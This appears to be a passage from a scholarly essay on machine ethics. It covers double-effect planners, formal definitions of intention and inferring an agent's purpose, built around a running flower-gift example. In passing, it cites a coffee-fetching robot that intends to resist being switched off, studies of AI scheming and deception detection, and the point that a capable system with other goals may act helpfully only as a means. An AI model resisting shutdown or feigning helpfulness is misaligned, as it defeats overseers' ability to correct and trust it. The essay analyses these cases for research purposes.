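Pulling the lever in the ordinary trolley case meets all five conditions. The man's death is not a means, because the five people would survive even without it, and the total utility is 5 − 1 = 4. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a bridge into its path. Lindner and colleagues give pushing a utility of −1, so the plan fails the first condition. It also fails the fourth, because the tram would reach the five people if the man were not lying dead on the track.

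Bob's plan passes, as his gift did under the 2017 conditions, and so does the kinder Bob's.

The definition correctly identifies Alice's happiness as a means to Bob's goal. But the fourth condition applies only to means with a negative utility, so it does not apply to her happiness. The Kantian objection to Bob rests on her happiness being a means, a fact that the planning task contains but double effect does not use.

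Two of the conditions depend on the final state in ways that can give strange results. Suppose Alice's grandmother has just died, and the modeller includes this with a utility of −5. The total after Bob's gift is −3, so the plan fails the fifth condition and Bob is not permitted to bring Alice flowers. Lindner and colleagues describe the condition as requiring a plan to bring about more good than bad, but it also counts good and bad facts that the plan did not bring about. Comparing the final state with what would have happened without the plan would be closer to their description.

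The other problem is harm that is over by the end of the plan. Suppose Bob hides Alice's cat for an afternoon and then returns it to please Celia, who loves watching reunions. Alice's distress is a means to her relief, and so to Celia's pleasure. But nobody is distressed in the final state, so the plan doesn't violate the fourth condition. If the modeller gives hiding the cat a utility of 0, the plan passes.

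Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to carry such facts forward, for instance by adding a record that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true. This would lower the total in the fifth condition, but it would not be enough for the fourth. If we delete the record "Alice was distressed", the reunion still happens, because it depended on the distress, not the record. The record therefore counts as a side effect. The modeller would also have to make Alice's relief depend on the record.

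### Bob wins a bet

In another variant, which Lindner and colleagues do not consider, Celia plays no part. A friend bets Bob that he can't make Alice happy by the end of the day. No money is at stake and Bob just wants to win, so the modeller gives winning a utility of 0. Bob still buys the flowers and gives them to Alice. Only the last event and the goal condition change.

```
Event:          friend concedes (time 3)
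                                needs:  Alice is happy
                                effect: Bob has won
Goal condition: Bob has won
```

Alice's happiness is again a means, because without it the friend would not concede.

| Condition | Flowers to please Celia | Flowers to win the bet |
|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | Passes | Passes |
| Some goal is good | Passes, since Celia's happiness has a utility of 1 | Fails, since winning has a utility of 0 |
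| No goal is bad | Passes | Passes |
| No harm is a means | Passes, since there is no harm | Passes, since there is no harm |
| The total is positive | Passes, with a total of 2 | Passes, with a total of 1 |

Under this version of double effect, Bob is not permitted to make Alice happy in order to win the bet. Her happiness is a good result and he planned it, but a good brought about only as a means does not count towards the second condition. Alice's happiness didn't count in the original case either. That case passes only because Celia's happiness is Bob's goal.

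The failure comes from equating what Bob intends with his goal, although he also intends Alice's happiness as his means. The fourth condition compensates for this when a means is harmful, but no condition gives an agent credit for a good means.

Other programs could reach a different result. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes a double-effect reasoner in Juno, a new implementation of HERA. It also requires the agent to intend a positive consequence. If Juno lets a modeller list Alice's happiness among Bob's intentions, as the 2017 HERA rules do, Bob could pass its double-effect test.

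Bob's action doesn't seem wrong just because his goal is neutral. If reading a newspaper has a utility of 0, the same condition forbids turning on a light to read one. A modeller could avoid this by giving every innocent purpose a small positive utility. With a utility of 0.01 for winning, Bob's plan passes, although nothing has changed for Alice. It seems better to apply double effect only to plans that cause some harm, as philosophers intended. Bob could then give the flowers in both cases, and anyone who objects to his using Alice would need a different principle.

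### How much work it takes to check a plan

Checking the flower plan takes one deletion, because only one event makes Alice happy. If 20 actions in a plan produced the same harmful fact, there would be more than a million subsets to try. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan for double effect is *co-NP-complete*, which describes the worst case. One set of deletions that makes the goal fail is enough to prove that a plan fails the fourth condition, and anyone can confirm this by running the plan again. Proving that a plan passes requires ruling out every such set, and computer scientists know of no method that always does this quickly. The other four conditions are easy to check.

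The *do-no-harm principle* belongs to the same class. It permits a plan only if every harm in the final state would still be there whichever actions the agent left out. Lindner and colleagues prove its difficulty using the well-known problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. They build a plan with one action for each variable, so that keeping or leaving out the action corresponds to making the variable true or false. A quick method for judging plans by this principle would therefore also solve the logic problem quickly.

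The principle called deontology requires only that no action be bad in itself, so a program can check it by going through the plan once. Checking a plan against utilitarianism is *PSPACE-complete*, which most computer scientists believe is harder than co-NP-complete. The program has to make sure that no other plan leads to a better state, and this can be as hard as finding a plan in the first place. The same holds for a principle based on Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a plan if the final state contains a harm that another plan would have prevented. In both trolley cases this principle forbids every option, because each leads to a death that another would have prevented.

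### Other ways to represent intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent intention with an operator in a formal logic, so that the program can reason about statements such as "Bob intends that Alice is happy". Ordinary logic has trouble with such statements because it allows us to replace one description of a thing with another. In their example, someone knows that the owner of a knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. If Moe owns the knife, ordinary logic leads to the false conclusion that this person knows that Moe is the killer. Similarly, if Alice is the florist's landlady, Bob can intend to please Alice without intending to please the florist's landlady.

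Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also argue that an agent's intentions can't be inferred from its utilities. Suppose two self-driving cars with the same utilities and options must each hit either a human or a dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Both hit the dog, but only the car without that intention complies with the doctrine of double effect. Similarly, most people assign a high utility to winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they don't expect to succeed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that no one can verify that a system follows the doctrine without access to its intentions.

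In their trolley simulations, they derive the intention from a duty. The agent ought to save two people on the track and believes that it ought to, so the logic allows the conclusion that it intends to save them. The program took a total of 0.57 seconds to check the conditions on prohibited acts and on intention for the switch and footbridge cases. Only the condition on harmful means distinguished the two cases. Bob has no duty to please Celia, so a modeller would have to enter his intention directly.

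Their logic has another test for a means, besides the one for planners. To find out whether one effect is a means to another, we remove every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the first effect and see whether the second still follows. If we remove the stone from a story about a stone breaking a window, the window stays whole. They concede that the test is imperfect when the two effects share an object. If somebody hits a window with a bat, removing everything involved in the hit also removes the window.

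If Celia enjoys seeing people give flowers and pays no attention to how the recipient feels, this test wrongly counts Alice's happiness as a means. The test removes everything about Alice, including the gift, so Celia's happiness no longer follows. The error arises because Bob does need Alice, a fact that Reading 1 of the Kantian rule leaves out.

Two recent logics address narrower problems. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) presents a logic designed to avoid the conclusion that agents intend every side effect they foresee. That conclusion follows when a logic treats two things as interchangeable because the agent knows they always occur together. Bob may know that Alice will get her flowers if and only if the florist makes her profit, but it shouldn't follow that he intends the profit. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* represents a maxim as a pair of an action and its purpose. For Bob, the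 action would be giving Alice flowers and the purpose would be Celia's happiness. A rational agent who acts on this maxim must believe that the gift is a cause of Celia's happiness, but the pair doesn't include Alice's happiness, which is how the gift makes Celia happy.

### Other ways to represent cause

Other researchers have focused on what counts as a cause. Fiona Berreby and her colleagues formalized double effect in 2015 using logic programming, in which the computer works out what follows from a set of rules. They avoid asking what would have happened otherwise. Lindner and colleagues report that Berreby's group identifies causes by simple features of how the rules are written. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya also use logic programming, but they do ask what would have happened otherwise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that Pereira and Saptawijaya do this to test whether a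 harm is a means. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) surveys this field and lists three systems by Pereira and his co-authors, whose work covers both double and triple effect.

In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) continue Berreby's line of work and criticise the but-for test in the earlier HERA papers with an example about a polluted lake. One factory makes loudspeakers and another makes life-saving medicines. If either discharges its wastewater into the lake, a village downstream loses its drinking water. When both discharge their wastewater, neither discharge is a but-for cause of the harm.

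They instead use the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which they take from the legal scholar Richard Wright. A condition causes a result if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held beforehand and were together enough to produce the result, and the set would not have been enough without it. If the factories discharge at the same time, both are causes, but if the loudspeaker factory discharges first and its discharge alone is too much for the village's treatment plant, it is the only cause.

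The NESS test can handle one version of the telephone call to Celia. If her sister rings at the moment Celia sees Alice smile, Alice's happiness and the call are both causes of Celia's happiness. But if the sister rings earlier, Celia is already happy when Alice gets her flowers, so Alice's happiness causes nothing further, even though Bob was relying on it as before. Sarmiento and colleagues want a purely factual test of cause, independent of any judgment about responsibility, and it would be unreasonable to expect such a test to identify what Bob was relying on.

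### When the result is uncertain

Bob may not know whether Alice will like the flowers. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that Lindner and colleagues' methods assume every action has a definite result, and they develop a method that uses probabilities.

In their main example, a diabetic called Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits for his next delivery, which is two hours away, he has a 40 per cent chance of surviving each hour, and so a 16 per cent chance of surviving both. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both of them live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 per cent chance that both die. With a utility of −10 for each death, the expected utility of stealing is −5.

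Kolker and colleagues imagine looking back from each possible outcome and ask whether the agent could have avoided a moral violation by choosing an action less likely to lead to one. The agent then chooses the course with the lowest probability of ending in this kind of justified regret, rather than simply choosing the action with the highest expected utility. The method can apply several moral theories at once and rank some above others.

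In this model, a moral judgment depends on the state before an action, the action and the state after it. The modeller would have to include Bob's goals in the states to distinguish the original Bob from the kinder one.

Other recent work tries to make ethical planning easier to set up. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a user enters a planning problem and some general principles, and a language model drafts specific rules from them. The user corrects the rules, ranks them by priority and reviews the resulting code before a planner produces the plan. Each rule has ethical features, such as dishonesty, so the system might well catch Bob if he lies to Alice. It would need a rule about goals to catch him if he is honest but has the wrong goal. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) cites a different approach from 2025 by Hayashi and colleagues, who connect a planner to external programs that check plans for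 legal and ethical problems.

### Explaining the verdict

A user who hears only that a plan is impermissible won't know what to change. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes how to generate reasons for verdicts under deontology, utilitarianism and a simplified do-no-harm principle. Suppose a plan has three actions, and the second and third are bad in themselves. Under deontology, the badness of either one is a *sufficient reason* to forbid the plan, but neither is needed for the verdict, since the other would be enough. The *necessary reason* combines the two, and it shows the user that both actions must be removed.

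Their system also answers questions of the form "Why A rather than B?" It adds B and the user's chosen principle to the planning problem as requirements and looks for a new plan. If no permissible plan includes B, the system drops the principle and searches again, so that it can explain what is wrong with B. It then shows the reasons for the two verdicts side by side. An earlier paper, *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a care robot that can get an elderly man, Frank, to exercise by lying to him or by begging him. Under deontology, the explanation is that lying to Frank is bad and begging him is not.

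In the 2022 paper, Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people understand a robot's principle. They recruited 300 people online and analysed 245 responses after excluding anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read the ordinary trolley case and a robot's verdict on it, with an explanation based on one of the three principles. Half of the six versions also explained the verdict on the alternative action. Participants then read the footbridge case and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts, such as that pushing the man is ethical or that neither option is ethical.

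People's predictions depended strongly on which principle they had seen. Those who had read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing the man than did those who had read either of the other explanations. The deontological and utilitarian robots had both permitted pulling the lever, so participants must have learned something from the reasons as well as the verdict. Also explaining the alternative made no statistically significant difference. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the comparison for themselves.

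The study had no group that saw a verdict without an explanation, so it doesn't measure how much better people do with one. It also tested only simple principles and a single new dilemma. Krarup and colleagues expect that a principle with several rules, such as double effect, may require an explanation of the principle itself. For example, the reason given for forbidding Bob's bet would be that winning it is not good. That is correct under the second condition, but a user who had never heard of the condition would probably conclude that the robot disapproved of gambling.

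## How to tell an agent's real purpose from its stated goal

An explanation of a verdict on Bob is only as reliable as the goal someone entered for him. Anyone who wants the gift to pass Lindner and Bentzen's test can add Alice's happiness to his goal set. The addition may be accurate, because Bob cared about Alice all along or has since come to care about her. But it may also change how Bob is described without reflecting any change in what he wants.

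The program can't tell an agent's real purpose from its stated goal, because the goal set in a causal model doesn't affect what happens. A planner does use the goal to choose its plan, so changing the goal can change the plan.

### Flowers or chocolates

The following example does not come from the literature. Bob can spend 20 dollars on flowers for Alice, which will please both Alice and Celia, or 10 dollars on chocolates for Celia, which will please only Celia. A planner looks for the cheapest way to reach its goal, so it buys the chocolates if the goal is Celia's happiness alone and the flowers if the goal is that both women are happy. Including Alice's happiness in the goal therefore changes what Bob buys and costs him an extra 10 dollars.

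Both planners buy flowers if the shop runs out of chocolates or if the chocolates cost 25 dollars. In the original story, Lindner and Bentzen give Bob no other gift to choose from, so his behaviour also fits either goal set. An added goal makes a real difference only if it would change what the agent does in some situation, though not necessarily the present one. An engineer can look for such a situation by running the planner with other prices, but with a human Bob one has to wait for or arrange a sale on chocolates.

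An engineer could also cheat by planning with one goal set and testing with another. Suppose the chocolates have sold out, so a planner that aims only at Celia's happiness chooses the flowers. The engineer adds Alice's happiness to the goal set before running the Kantian test, and the plan passes. Next week the chocolates are back in stock, and the planner buys those instead. To prevent this, the planner and the moral test should use the same goal set. Lindner and colleagues' goal condition for plans already serves both purposes.

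More options make it easier to tell goals apart. Suppose the shop also sells a book for 15 dollars that only Alice would enjoy. Bob buys the book if he cares only about Alice, but he still buys the flowers if he wants to please both women, because the book and the chocolates together would cost 25 dollars.

A single purchase still doesn't establish Bob's goal. If he would pay 5 dollars extra to please Alice, he buys the chocolates at the original prices but would buy the flowers if they dropped to 14 dollars. So choosing the chocolates shows only that her happiness isn't worth another 10 dollars to him, not that he is indifferent to her. Choosing the flowers shows only that something about them was worth the extra money. Perhaps Bob wants the florist to notice him. We could check by having him order online, but some other set of goals will always predict the same purchases.

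### Working out what Bob intends from what he values

Researchers have tried to derive an agent's intentions from its preferences and choices instead of reading them from a list, but they have not agreed on a definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites a well-known textbook in which Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown call the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell".

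Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that an agent assigns a probability to each way the world might work and a utility to each complete outcome, then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if the agent would not have acted had the act not affected that outcome.

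To make this precise, they compare the act with a *reference set* of alternatives, such as doing nothing. We imagine that the agent takes one of the alternatives, but we fix certain outcomes as they would have been if he had acted. He *intends to affect* those outcomes if two conditions hold:

1. With the outcomes fixed, some alternative is at least as good for him as the act.
2. Fixing only some of those outcomes would not have been enough to make this so.

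The definition refers to sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons, each sufficient for acting. In one example, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, though he would plant it to kill either one. If we fix only Rufus's death, so that Rufus dies whatever Louis does, Louis still plants the bomb to kill Sibella. He has no reason to plant it once we fix both deaths, so he intends both.

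An agent *intends to bring about* a particular result only if he also thinks it possible and would not prefer any other possible result. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation for lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend that result.

Suppose that, for the original Bob, Celia's happiness is worth 30, Alice's is worth nothing, the flowers cost 20, and the only alternative is to do nothing. Giving the flowers is worth 10 to him and doing nothing is worth 0. Now suppose Alice will be happy whatever Bob does. Celia will then be happy too, so doing nothing is worth 30 and Bob no longer has a reason to buy flowers. This shows that he intends Alice's happiness, and the same calculation shows that he intends Celia's. If instead the florist will make her profit whatever Bob does, doing nothing is still worth 0 and he still buys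 the flowers, so he does not intend her profit.

The definition therefore counts means as intended, as philosophers usually do, so it is a poor substitute for a goal set. If a programmer filled Bob's goal set with everything Bob intends in this sense, the set would include Alice's happiness, and Lindner and Bentzen's rule would permit Bob's gift in the original case.

The kinder Bob causes a different problem. Suppose each woman's happiness is worth 30 to him, so that giving the flowers is worth 40. If we fix Alice's happiness, doing nothing is worth 60, so he no longer buys the flowers. This means he intends to make Alice happy. If we fix only Celia's happiness, doing nothing is worth 30, and he still buys the flowers for Alice's sake. Fixing both would stop him, but so would fixing Alice's alone, so the pair fails the second condition. By this test, the kinder Bob does not intend to make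 Celia happy.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same difficulty using the example of a student who studies to get good grades and, through the grades, a job. Each is worth 10 to her, and studying lowers her utility by 1. By their definition, she does not intend to get the job. They repair the model by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her, which separates the grades as a means from what she values about them. For Bob, we could separate Alice's delight, which Celia sees, from the better week it gives Alice, which Bob cares about. Bob would not buy flowers if the better week and Celia's happiness were both guaranteed, but he would if only one were, so he intends both.

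The repair works, but it makes Bob's intention depend on how finely the model describes Alice's week. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of dependence. In the loop version of the trolley case, their agent intends to hit the man on the track but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death. Oddly, the kinder Bob also has this problem only if he cares enough about Alice to buy the flowers for her alone. If her happiness were worth 15 to him instead of 30, giving the flowers would be worth 25. Holding Celia's happiness fixed would then stop him from giving them, so he would intend Celia's happiness.

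What we take an agent to intend also depends on which alternatives we compare his action with. If we compare the flowers only with the chocolates, the kinder Bob intends Alice's happiness but not Celia's, because the chocolates would have pleased Celia anyway. That seems right if we are asking why he bought flowers rather than chocolates, but it would be wrong if we were asking why he went shopping. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a similar case in which someone takes a job that pays 1,000 dollars and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is unemployment, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is a job that pays the same and would please his parents.

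### How much difference Bob made

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a *degree of blameworthiness*, a number from 0 to 1 that does not depend on intention. For each alternative, they calculate how much more likely the act made the outcome than the alternative would have, then reduce the result if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent.

```
difference = P(outcome if he acts) - P(outcome if he takes the alternative)
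             (or 0 if this is negative)

degree     = difference x (N - extra cost of the alternative) / N
```

The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative. N is larger than the cost of any available act, and a smaller N gives costs more weight. The probabilities need not be the agent's own. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he should have had.

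Suppose Alice has a 90 per cent chance of being happy if she gets flowers and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. If Bob gives her the flowers, his degree of blameworthiness for her happiness is the difference, 0.7. "Blameworthy" is a strange word for a good outcome, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose a separate measure of praise for good outcomes, which is zero unless the agent intended the outcome. If Bob buys chocolates instead and Alice is not happy, the difference is again 0.7, but the flowers would have cost 10 more. With N, the parameter that scales this cost, set to 40, his degree of blameworthiness for her not being happy is 0.7 × 30/40, or about 0.53.

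The original Bob and the kinder Bob get the same degree, 0.7, for the flowers. The degree measures what Bob could have changed and what he would have had to give up to change it, so we would still have to find his purpose separately.

### Inferring a purpose from one choice

The definition of intention requires Bob's utilities, which an observer can't see directly. An earlier paper, *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015), deals with an observer who sees only what the agent does. It represents a decision as a diagram whose nodes stand for the agent's choices, the facts that depend on them, and the utilities. It defines an intention as a minimal set of nodes whose removal would change the agent's best policy. Like the later definition, this one counts means as intended. In the loop case, the agent intends to hit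 the man but not to kill him. The original Bob also intends Alice's happiness under this definition, because without it the flowers could not please Celia.

The observer starts with probabilities for what the agent might want and which norms he might follow. A program draws many possible agents at random according to these probabilities, works out what each would do, and discards those who would have acted differently from the real agent. The share of the remaining agents who have a given intention is an estimate of its probability.

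For example, suppose an observer thinks Bob is equally likely to be the original Bob or the kinder one. When both gifts are on sale, the kinder Bob buys flowers 90 per cent of the time and the original Bob, perhaps by mistake, 10 per cent of the time. If Bob buys flowers, the probability that he is the kinder Bob rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If the chocolates have sold out, both would buy flowers, so the purchase is not evidence of which Bob he is, and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

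Even a revealing choice can have more than one explanation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagine someone who turns a trolley away from two strangers and onto his own brother. He may believe that all lives count equally, or he may want his brother dead.

In a test of the model, 100 people recruited online read trolley stories in which a man called Hank throws a switch. The stories used 11 combinations of people on the tracks, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. Participants answered yes or no to whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank threw it in order to kill whoever was on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill whoever was on the main track. They also used a slider to indicate whether Hank thought that all lives should be valued equally or only those of loved ones.

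In every combination, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill. They most often thought he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when the brother was on the side track. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97. The model had five free parameters, which makes a close fit easier, but a version with three still reached 0.95. To predict permissibility, the model weighted the inferred intention at 0.8 and the number of lives saved or lost at 0.2.

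This is good evidence about how people attribute intentions, but it can't show that they do so correctly, because Hank is fictional and there is no fact about what he wanted. The model also starts from a low probability that anyone wants people dead. That is reasonable for trolley cases, but the right starting assumption about people who give flowers is less clear.

The paper also describes a case in which throwing a switch makes sense only as part of a plan. A trolley is heading for one person, and the agent diverts it towards five. A second switch further along can send it onto an empty track. If he means to throw that one as well, he intends to save all six. Someone who judged his purpose after the first switch would get it badly wrong.

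### What Bob does if the outcome is guaranteed

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. In the simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an act if another act would be just as good for him, were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. But he would still light the fire if her car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

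This account explicitly counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. These steps count as intended because the robot would skip any of them that was going to happen anyway.

Their idea gives a set of tests we can run on both Bobs in the flower case. We again assume that Alice's happiness is worth 30 to the kinder Bob and that the alternative is doing nothing.

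| What will happen anyway | Original Bob | Kinder Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice will be happy, and Celia will see it | Does not buy flowers | Does not buy flowers |
| Celia will be happy | Does not buy flowers | Buys flowers |
| The florist will make her profit | Buys flowers | Buys flowers |

Both Bobs intend Alice's happiness, and only the test with Celia shows for which of them it is also an end. A judge who merely collected the outcomes that Bob intends would miss this. (Read strictly, the table also implies that the kinder Bob does not intend Celia's happiness, which is the student's problem with the job again.)

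Ward and colleagues criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner for allowing an agent to intend things it can't influence. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gets credit for every minute someone watches. The algorithm would do best if the user fell asleep with the app running, but it has no way of causing that. Under the earlier definition, it intends for the user to fall asleep and does not intend ordinary watching, which is the wrong way round. Ward and colleagues prove that under their own definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, in the world as the agent understands it, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome.

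They do this partly by asking in which circumstances an outcome is intended, which causes a problem if Celia's sister might ring with good news that would make Celia happy without the flowers. Suppose the chance of a call is 20 per cent, Celia's happiness is worth 30 to the original Bob, and the flowers cost 20. Giving them is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 6, so he gives them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner average over both possibilities, and by their definition Bob intends to affect Alice's happiness whether or not the sister rings. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of circumstances in which guaranteeing the outcome would remove his reason to act. Guaranteeing Alice's happiness on the days when the sister doesn't ring is enough. So if she does ring, by their definition Bob did not intentionally cause Alice's happiness, even though he bought the flowers to make her happy and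 they did.

Ward and colleagues add this condition to exclude lucky accidents. They imagine a spy who signals to an enemy submarine to lure it into a minefield. If the signal never arrives and the submarine sails into the mines by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause that. But Alice's happiness is not an accident of this kind, because she would not have been happy anyway. The older definition seems better on this point.

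### When nobody wrote the goal down

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that does not require knowing the agent's utilities. An observer guarantees an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always responds to changes in the best possible way and departs from its default behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Few real agents meet these conditions, but the test can be applied to systems that learned their behaviour from training and were never given a goal.

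They apply the test to other researchers' earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in front of the trained player, the player ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin was the designers' goal and had earned the reward, but by this test the player did not intend to get it. A player trained with coins in varied places stopped for the coin, so by the same test it intended to get it.

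Suppose a care robot was rewarded during training whenever Celia smiled, and so learned to hand Alice flowers. If it learned this as a habit, with no model of why it works, it will keep handing over flowers when Alice is already happy. By the behavioural test, the robot doesn't intend Alice's happiness, even as a means. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, a 2025 paper, might support the view that it does. The paper uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which someone acts with intent if he wants a result, believes that his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. A reward could count as the want and a learned tendency as the belief, though the paper concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far.

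If we retrained the robot in a home where Alice was always happy, it would presumably lose the habit. Whether her happiness is a means may therefore depend on whether we judge the robot as it is now or the training that shaped it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes a version of the second approach. It adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to the design, so an outcome is intentional if the algorithm is built the way it is in order to cause that outcome. This moves the question from the robot to its designers, which helps when they knew what they were building but wouldn't have helped in the coin example.

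### Language models and the reasons they give

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Such a model looks easier to judge than a video-game player because it can answer Anscombe's question "Why?" fluently, but they did not rely on its answers to that question. In one conversation, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that it had intended him to get help.

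In another conversation, they instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana" and told it that he would say this only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered him towards "monkey" and, once he had said it, moved on to "banana". So the test detected a means as well as an end, though the instructions had more or less supplied the means.

In a third conversation, the test gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to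 make the explosive. Similarly, if we tell Bob that Celia will be happy anyway, he may guess that we are checking up on him and buy the flowers to look good.

Newer models have long since replaced the one used in these demonstrations. More recent studies compare models' stated preferences with their choices over many decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models four kinds of medical case, including heart disease and diabetes. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of illness and separately chose whether to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then calculated which penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals would best explain the choices. They needed the probabilities because different combinations of values and beliefs can lead to the same choice. Similarly,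 if Bob buys chocolates, he may care about Alice but think that she hates flowers.

The method assumes that a model chooses with some randomness, usually but not always picking the option with the lowest expected loss. It can recover only the ratios between losses, such as how many times worse a missed illness is than a false alarm.

We could use the same method on a robot that shops for Alice and Celia. We vary the prices many times and record what it buys. If it chooses flowers about half the time when they cost 4 dollars more than chocolates, and hardly ever when they cost 10 dollars more, it treats Alice's happiness as worth about 4 dollars. If it readily spends 10 dollars or more on Celia but reports that the two women matter equally to it, its stated goal does not match its choices.

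Yamin and colleagues found discrepancies of this sort in GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. The systems' decisions were fairly consistent, so it made some sense to describe them as pursuing goals. But all of them struggled to describe how much weight their choices gave to different bad outcomes, and to adopt different weights when the prompt specified them. These systems date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

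The trouble with adopting new costs is another form of the problem with the relabelled goal. An engineer might try to make a robot that runs on a language model care about Alice by adding a line to its instructions telling it to. A new goal was certain to affect the planner's search, but with a language model the engineer has to check whether the added line changes what the robot buys, and by how much.

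*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports a consistent gap, across a range of models, between the preferences they express and what they act to obtain. The study left out the most advanced models because of their cost, and it acknowledges that preference-seeking behaviour could appear in settings it did not cover. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that preferences measured in dedicated tasks do not consistently account for how models play strategic games. Estimating a model's preferences jointly with its decision-making tendencies gives better predictions. Those tendencies also matter when inferring an agent's purpose from its shopping, since an agent may buy the wrong gift because it plans badly.

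### Whether there is a real purpose to find

Some researchers doubt that there is a single right answer about an agent's real purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can guess an animal's drives fairly well because most animals want to eat, mate and stay alive. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and many combinations would predict the same behaviour. There may be no fact about which combination it has. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises studies of AI scheming for describing models in terms of beliefs and desires when the findings don't support this. It adds that attributing intentions to a model is contested because prompts can make the same model play many roles.

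The worry about roles seems to me more serious for a robot in Bob's position than the worry that several sets of goals fit the same behaviour. That is true of Bob too, and we still learn a good deal about our friends. But Bob's goals usually stay the same from one day to the next. If a robot cares about Alice under one set of instructions and ignores her under another, we learn little about its behaviour under the second set from a month of observing it under the first.

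One could also look inside the system, which *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes doing alongside behavioural tests. It warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may be helpful as a way to achieve them. Likewise, the original Bob is nice to Alice because it gets him what he wants, and as long as it does, his conduct looks like the kinder Bob's. The paper also notes that evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems is still limited and hard to interpret.

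For some purposes it is enough to treat a system as if it had goals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A care home that buys the robot wants to know whether Alice will still get flowers when Celia stops visiting. It needs only an "as-if" goal that predicts the answer, and it can find one by running the robot for a few weeks with Celia away.

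## How much credit an agent deserves for a good it produced as a means

We can use an as-if goal to predict whether a robot will keep bringing Alice flowers, but whether Bob deserves praise depends on why he gave her flowers. Suppose the original story is correct and he pleased her only for Celia's sake. How much credit does he deserve for Alice's happiness?

### Kant's honest shopkeeper

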